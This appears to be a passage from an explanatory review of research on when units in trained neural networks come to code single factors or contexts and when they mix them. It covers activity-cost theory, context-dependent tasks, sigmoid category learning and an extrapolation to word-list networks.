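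A unit that codes one factor can also appear to code several if the researcher does not know all the factors. Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks to track three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination. Each unit coded the position of one object. When the researchers analysed only two of the objects, units that coded the third object's position appeared to respond to both.

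### Recurrent networks with rhythms and rewards

In a recurrent network, the combinations of factor values that occur depend on how the factors change over time. Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to produce two waves of different frequencies. If one frequency was a whole-number multiple of the other, units mixed the two waves. With other ratios, such as 2:3 or an irrational number, each unit carried one wave.

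The same arithmetic explains this. If two waves between −1 and 1 have separate units, their constants add a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The lowest value of cos(*t*) + cos(2*t*) is −1.125, so a unit that adds them needs a constant of only 1.125, with a penalty of 1.125² ≈ 1.27. For cos(2*t*) + cos(3*t*), the lowest value is about −1.63 and the penalty is 2.67. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the sum comes arbitrarily close to −2 and the penalty approaches 4. ReLU networks that received pulses at two frequencies and had to produce waves at their sum and difference followed the same pattern.

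In another test, a recurrent network with ReLUs learned to reproduce the activity of a randomly connected network. The researchers controlled which combinations of activity occurred. Units stayed specialised when correlations increased, as long as the extreme combinations still occurred. Units became mixed when the extreme combinations disappeared, and more slowly when these combinations only became rarer.

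The last of these tasks resembles experiments on rats. A network moved through simulated rooms and reported both its own position and its displacement from a reward. The reward could be anywhere in some rooms and was in one of two fixed places in the others. Separate units coded position and reward unless every room had fixed rewards, in which case units mixed the two. The researchers use this result to explain why rewards changed the spatial code of some neurons in one rat experiment but left it purely spatial in another.

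In *Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations Depends on Task Variable Range Independence*, Dorrell also applies the theory to working memory. Recordings from the prefrontal cortex only sometimes show different memories in orthogonal subspaces, and Dorrell attributes this variation to task structure.

### Where the theory fails, and recent extensions

The original version of the 2022 proof had an error. It did not state that activations must be weighted sums of the factors, and without that assumption the result is false. In a corrected version, Whittington and colleagues give a counterexample with four units:

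| Unit | Activation |
|---|---|
| 1 | (*e*₁ + *e*₂) ÷ √2 if positive, otherwise 0 |
| 2 | (*e*₁ − *e*₂) ÷ √2 if positive, otherwise 0 |
| 3 | −(*e*₁ + *e*₂) ÷ √2 if positive, otherwise 0 |
| 4 | −(*e*₁ − *e*₂) ÷ √2 if positive, otherwise 0 |

Every unit responds to both factors, and the output layer can still recover them exactly. The code has an activity cost of 2/3, half that of the best code made of weighted sums, because cutting off the negative part removes the need for constants. Mixing the factors does not lower the cost, since four units for the positive and negative parts of *e*₁ and *e*₂ would also have a cost of 2/3. With this kind of unit, an activity cost no longer favours one factor per unit, so the evidence for nonlinear networks comes from the training experiments, not the proof.

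Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, worked out when it pays to split a factor into a positive and a negative part, in other words when to use both ON and OFF units. For a factor that is never negative, the cheapest code has only ON units if

share of cases in which the factor is 0 > (mean)² ÷ mean of the squares

If a factor is 0 in some cases and spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the rest, OFF units disappear once it is 0 in more than 43% of cases. For a factor that is either absent or present, such as a letter, they disappear once it is absent in more than 50% of cases.

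The paper also extends the condition on combinations to factors that affect the data in similar ways. The penalty on weights then encourages similar codes for these factors. Depending on the direction of the similarity, this can make the optimal code mix factors it would otherwise separate, or the reverse. It also finds that if the units' responses differ enough from one another, any rotation other than a reordering of the units would make some activations negative. All the optimal networks then contain the same set of units, so the responses of single units are meaningful.

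### Units for one context

Specialised units can also develop without an activity cost. Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, trained feed-forward networks on tasks whose rules depended on context. Their example is a shopper who wants ripe fruit for a snack now but less ripe fruit for tomorrow.

The networks had 600 input units and 200 ReLU hidden units. Each stimulus combined three relevant features, four irrelevant ones and one of two contexts, and every feature had two possible values. The networks learned between one and 20 yes-or-no tasks at once, each with a different random rule in each context. The reported training settings include no cost on activity or weights.

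The networks differed in how they received the stimuli. In the low-dimensional input, each feature and context had its own direction across the input units, so similar stimuli had similar patterns. In the high-dimensional input, each of the 256 combinations had its own direction, so even stimuli that differed in only one feature had unrelated patterns. Other networks received a blend of the two.

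Johnston and Fusi counted a hidden unit as specialised if its average activation was below .01 in every context but one. Specialised units developed only when the low-dimensional part of the input was strong enough, and the number of tasks made little difference.

With the low-dimensional input, an output unit cannot apply opposite rules directly. If ripe fruit is the right choice in one context and the wrong choice in the other, ripeness needs a positive weight in the first and a negative weight in the second. Hidden units that are active in only one context solve this, because each group can have its own output weights. With the high-dimensional input, an output unit could learn the answer for each input combination separately, so the hidden units do not have to specialize by context.

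To test this account, the researchers trained networks on each part of the input alone. Specialised units began to disappear at about the blend where networks started to learn faster from the high-dimensional part. Adding irrelevant features slowed learning from that part, and specialised units then survived in blends with less low-dimensional input.

Networks with high-dimensional inputs still separated the contexts if they learned enough tasks, but in different subspaces instead of different units. Some of the apparent loss of specialisation is therefore a rotation of the representation away from individual units. Johnston and Fusi (2026) report in *When and why modular representations emerge* the same dependence on low-dimensional input for complex behaviour more generally.

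Specialised units need not be localist for a context. For example, a unit that is silent throughout context 2 and responds to half the stimuli in context 1 counts as specialised, but its B-sel is 0 because it is also silent for the other half of the context 1 stimuli.

### Activation function and initial connections

*Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge* (Mastrogiuseppe, Hiratani and Latham, 2023) describes how learning two categories changes a hidden layer of sigmoid units. In the simpler task, the network learned to assign ten of 20 random stimuli to category A and the other ten to category B. The input patterns were orthogonal, so members of a category had nothing in common except the correct answer.

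The researchers compared how much a unit's activation differed between stimuli from different categories and between stimuli from the same one:

selectivity = (*D*₍different₎ − *D*₍same₎) ÷ (*D*₍different₎ + *D*₍same₎)

*D* is the average squared difference in activation. Average selectivity started near zero and increased in every network that learned the task, whatever its settings. It also increased in a harder task with eight stimuli and eight context cues, where the category of each stimulus depended on the context. In that task, units became more selective for context as well.

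This standard is much weaker than requiring a gap. Suppose a unit averages .6 for category A and .4 for category B, with a standard deviation of .1 within each. The unit scores .5, but with ten stimuli per category, its activations for A and B would usually overlap. The result is therefore consistent with the absence of localist units in Vankov and Bowers's networks.

The settings did change how selectivity was distributed. In one trained network, units that responded more strongly to A tended to respond less strongly to B (a correlation of −.64 across units), and about as many units preferred A as preferred B. In another network the correlation was .68, and far more units preferred A than B. Positive correlations were more likely when the sigmoid was steeper or needed more input to respond. They were less likely when the output weights learned faster relative to the hidden layer's weights,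 or when there were more stimuli.

The initial output weights largely determined which units became selective. Before training, a unit's selectivity was unrelated to the strength of its connection to the output (r = −.06). After training, selectivity correlated with that initial strength at .63 in one network and .68 in the other. The researchers' analysis assumes many more units than stimuli, so that each weight changes only slightly and the network keeps much of its initial structure.

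The size of the initial weights can also change the kind of solution a network finds. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) found that the variance of these weights determined how networks organised two context-dependent tasks. Activity in the frontal and parietal cortex of people doing the same kind of task resembled that of networks with low-variance initial weights. In Martin's word-list networks, by contrast, large initial weights mainly widened gaps already there by chance.

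### Would an activity cost favour word units?

None of these researchers analysed the word-list networks, so applying their results to those networks is an extrapolation. The presence of each word in a list can be treated as a factor. The networks' sigmoid units meet the theory's requirement of non-negative activations. Lists drawn freely from a vocabulary also supply many combinations of factors, since a list of two or more words can contain both words of any pair, only one of them, or neither.

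List length would matter if the network were penalized for the square of each unit's activation. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 when its word is in the list and 0 when it is not. A unit shared by two words has an activation of 2 when both are present, so its penalty is 4, while two separate units would have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. When at most one of the words is present, the penalties are equal. For lists of *k* words from a vocabulary of *n*, the shared unit's average penalty is higher by a fraction (*k* − 1) ÷ (*n* − 1).

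| Words per list | Extra cost of sharing, 30 words | Extra cost of sharing, 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.3% |
| 7 | 21% | 2.0% |

This matches the 2014 counts of localist word units, which rose with list length for 30 words and stayed at zero for 300. The threshold for OFF units also roughly fits the 2015 network. Each letter was absent from nine-tenths of the words, which favours ON units, and 29 of the 33 selective units were ON.

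But neither Bowers and colleagues nor Martin report a cost on activity, and without one the saving would not lead a network to avoid shared units. Martin's networks learned from the same kinds of list and developed no localist units, so a wide range of combinations is evidently not enough to produce them. The calculation also ignores the cost of weights and assumes that there are enough hidden units, but there were only 200 for 300 words.

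Input dimension is unlikely to explain the 2014 counts either. The letter codes produced more localist units than the code with one input unit per word, as Johnston and Fusi's result would suggest. However, 30 words span up to 28 dimensions in the letter codes and 30 in the other code, a much smaller difference than in their experiment.

Retraining Martin's networks with activity costs of different strengths would test the calculation directly. If the calculation is right, word units should become more common as the cost rises in networks that learn lists, but not in networks that learn single words.
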